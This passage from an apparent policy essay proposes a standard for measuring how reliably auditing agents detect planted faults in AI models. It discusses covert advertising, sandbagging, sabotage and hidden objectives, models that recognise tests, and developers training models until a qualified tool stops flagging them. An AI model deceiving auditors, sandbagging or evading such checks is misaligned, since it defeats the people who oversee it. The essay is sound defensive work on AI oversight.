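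Ghanem and Al-Bander come closest to requiring a measured rate. Reports would give the auditor's rate of false flags next to the detection figure, but only where someone had measured the auditor's performance. They also grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, whether auditor and model share components, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed and paid by a public body would score 3 for control, but if it used the same underlying model as the system under audit and scored 0 for shared components, the audit would score 0.

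### A draft detection standard

The seven clauses below combine crack inspection practice with the results of model-audit trials, but they are not a published standard. The example uses invented results for an investigator agent in the kind of covert-advertising trial proposed earlier, with 60 faulty models and 180 sound ones.

| Clause | Example entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the class of fault. | Undisclosed promotion of one company's products in one context |
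| 2. State how to measure the fault's size. | Share of answers to a fixed set of reference prompts that contain the promotion |
| 3. Report detection with a lower confidence bound, and the false-call rate at the same threshold. | a90/95 of 1.4%; no false calls on 180 sound models, so a rate below 1.7% with 95% confidence |
| 4. Test the auditor blind, on specimens that the auditor did not build. | All 240 models built and held by a separate organisation |
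| 5. State the conditions and exclusions. | Agent version 3.2; 1,000 answers per model; black-box tools only; English text; no conversations longer than ten turns |
| 6. Qualify again when the tool or the type of model changes. | Any new version of the agent; any model that answers in speech |
| 7. Say what follows from a find. | Independent check, search for related faults, repair and a new audit |

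A detection rate is more meaningful when it is measured on a narrow class of fault, but it then covers less. "Unsafe behaviour" would be too broad a class because it would pool faults that are easy to detect with ones that are hard. Covert advertising is narrow enough to test, but a developer would need separate results for sandbagging, sabotage and other faults.

For classes with no agreed measure of size, the auditor could report the share of specimens found instead of a curve. An auditor who found 54 out of 60 would report 90%, with a lower bound of about 81% at 95% confidence. The organisers would have to describe the specimens in detail, because without a size measure nobody could tell whether a later set was easier.

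The rule about who builds the specimens guards against overfitting, which happens when a tool works on the examples used to develop it but fails on new ones. This was a concern with Anthropic's investigator agent in the hidden-objective challenge. The organisers should also keep the specimens secret, because descriptions of the planted faults could otherwise enter the training data of later models, including those that power auditing agents.

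A separate organisation would therefore have to build the test models, keep them secure and run the trials. In the US nuclear industry, electricity companies jointly pay for this work and EPRI's centre carries it out. Developers could fund a similar centre for model audits, or a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute could take it on. Paying for the centre should not give a developer access to the test models. The centre would also need its own rules, since the NRC notes that the ASME code sets no requirements for whoever runs its tests. If the centre's staff also audited models, a different organisation would have to test those staff.

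Exclusions should cover records as well as tools. Ghanem and Al-Bander would require auditors to state whether each important record is complete, what it was drawn from and what was left out. They cite a survey of 3,413 web addresses in which 74 responses stopped at exactly the survey tool's size limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A cryptographic check could prove that nobody had altered such a record, but not that it was complete. In a model audit, a transcript cut off after ten turns is evidence only about those ten turns.

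Clause 6 is stricter for an investigator agent than for a human inspector. An agent both detects faults and interprets the results, so an update to its underlying model can change how it does either. Repeating the whole trial for every update would be expensive. Appendix VIII allows changed equipment to requalify on a smaller set of flaws or through an analysis of the change. An updated agent could similarly take a 29-of-29 test on new models with faults of the size it previously found 90% of the time, plus a set of sound models.

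A rise in false calls can also show that a tool is being used outside its limits. ENIQ recommends watching false calls closely in machine-learning systems. Inspectors see far more sound metal than flaws, so if unfamiliar data makes the software perform worse, the first sign is likely to be more false calls. Suppose an agent normally flags 1% of models, and independent checks clear most of the flagged models. If it flags 15% of a new type of model and the checks clear most of those too, its old detection rate probably doesn't apply to that type either.

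The last clause is necessary because finding one fault often doesn't lead auditors to the rest. An airline that finds a cracked fan blade can check others from the same batch of forgings. A developer who confirms a hidden objective should check other models trained on the same data. After repairing the model, the developer should have it audited again with a tool that wasn't used in the repair. Earlier clean audits of the faulty version count as misses if the fault was within their scope, and the centre can use them to check whether detection rates measured in trials match those in practice.

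### Would a number be false precision?

People can't build a specimen of a fault they haven't imagined, so a figure such as 90/95 could make an audit look more complete than it is. A certificate might carefully list its exclusions, but a press release would probably include only the figure.

Engineers face the same problem. Even an accurate, high detection rate for surface cracks would have been useless for the disk that burst in Chicago, because its cracks were deep inside. Engineers can at least use physics to extend results from the flaws they tested to similar ones. ENIQ expects the case for machine-learning software to rest more on experiments than on physical reasoning, and the same is probably true of auditing tools. How well a tool detects covert advertising is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect sabotage.

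A trial could partly measure how well auditors detect unexpected faults. The organisers could add models with, say, 12 further kinds of fault that they don't mention to the auditors, and report the results separately. If the auditors recognised four of the 12, the lower bound on their detection rate would be about 12% at 95% confidence. The test would still cover only the kinds of fault that the organisers had thought of.

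The objection is a good reason to reject any single score for a model's safety, but a weaker reason to reject a figure for how often auditors miss a named class of fault. Without that figure, readers have to guess the miss rate even for well-known faults.

### Can any current method be reliable enough?

Interpretability is the study of models' internal workings. Neel Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that neither interpretability nor black-box methods are likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. Black-box tests can fail if a model recognises them. Interpretability tools make errors, and finding no sign of deception doesn't prove there is none. Nanda once thought interpretability was a realistic path to high reliability, which he suggests might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping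 a catastrophe. He isn't very confident in his pessimistic forecast, partly because AI systems may do research that leads to better methods.

Even if a method achieved such a rate, it would be hard to demonstrate in a trial. The table shows how many faulty models an auditor would have to examine without a miss.

| Detection rate to demonstrate with 95% confidence | Faulty models needed |
|---|---|
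| 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The last figure is more than 50 times the number of models in *AuditBench*, so a standard that required 99.9% would in practice prevent anyone from claiming detection.

A standard can require auditors to measure their detection rate without requiring the rate to be high. An audit known to find half of all planted sabotage is still useful, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof that there is no sabotage. Nanda recommends combining many imperfect methods, including interpretability, whose errors may differ from those of other tools. A trial should test the combination as a whole, because multiplying the tools' separate miss rates would overstate their joint performance if they miss sabotage for the same reasons.

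This reply is weaker for models that are more capable than their auditors. The organisers would have to use less capable models as specimens, and a detection rate from those might not apply to a model that understands the audit better than the auditors do. Nanda's argument supports restricting what such models are allowed to do even after an audit finds nothing wrong.

### Will people train to pass the test?

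If a test is published, a company that sells an auditing agent could adjust the agent until it does well on the test specimens. An AI developer could also train a model until a qualified tool no longer flags it.

Secret specimens deal with much of the problem for auditors, but the number of attempts also needs a limit. An agent that finds 85% of faults has slightly less than a 1% chance of passing a test that requires 29 out of 29. If a company submitted 100 slightly different versions of that agent and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 59%. Human inspectors need time and money for each attempt, whereas a company can produce another version of an agent in minutes. The centre should therefore count every attempt, publish the total and use new specimens for retakes.

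For AI developers, the main protection is a rule about training. A developer who has used a qualified tool to train a model, or to choose between versions of it, should have to disclose that use, and the tool's published detection rate should no longer apply to that model. The centre could publish its definitions, scoring rules and results while keeping the specimens private.

Outsiders can't check whether hidden specimens are fair. The centre could release specimens after replacing them, if that was safe, and could let a few outside reviewers inspect the current set. A board of the kind Manheim and colleagues propose would have to keep paying for new specimens. Otherwise the standard would probably become a test of how well people had studied the old ones.

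### A pass mark, disclosure or limits on use

A regulator could turn detection rates into rules by setting a pass mark for auditors, by only requiring them to publish their results, or by tightening the limits on a model's use as detection gets weaker. The table applies these rules to clean audits by three hypothetical agents that look for covert advertising. The limit on use assumes that the regulator will tolerate 1,000 undisclosed promotions before the next audit, and that the model has a fault as large as the agent's a90/95.

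| Agent | a90/95, also the figure it would have to disclose | Pass mark of 0.5% | Uses allowed before the next audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | Pass | 2,000,000 |
| B | 0.4% | Pass | 250,000 |
| C | 0.6% | Fail | 167,000 |

A pass mark is easy to understand and enforce, which helps explain why the nuclear industry uses one for its inspectors. But A and B would both pass, although A can detect faults eight times rarer than B can, while C would fail despite being almost as good as B. An agent that has passed also has no further reason to improve. The published trials are too small to show what a sensible mark would be. For a difficult class such as sandbagging, the regulator might have to choose between a mark that no auditor could reach and one so low that passing would mean little.

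Compulsory disclosure avoids that choice and would produce the data needed to set a mark later. Disclosure works only if all auditors are tested on comparable specimens, which is another reason for a central organisation to hold them. On its own, disclosure could reward poor auditing. A developer who wants a clean report has a reason to hire the auditor least likely to find anything, and most chatbot users will never read the auditor's detection rate.

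Limits on use reverse that incentive. A developer who hired agent A could serve eight times as many requests between audits as one who hired agent B, so better detection would be worth paying for. Aircraft engineers already set inspection intervals this way. In the EU, the Commission might enforce such limits through its power to restrict market access.

Such limits depend on a measure of size and on someone deciding how many failures are tolerable. They also assume that early failures do limited harm. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the regulator would have to restrict the kind of use instead of the number of uses. For example, it could keep a model away from power grid controls until auditors could show a stated detection rate for sabotage.

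Disclosure is the most practical first rule, because the other two need measurements that hardly anyone has made. Regulators could then limit the use of models for faults whose size can be measured in practice, such as covert advertising. A pass mark would be most useful as a basic screen for auditors, which is how the nuclear industry uses it, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe.
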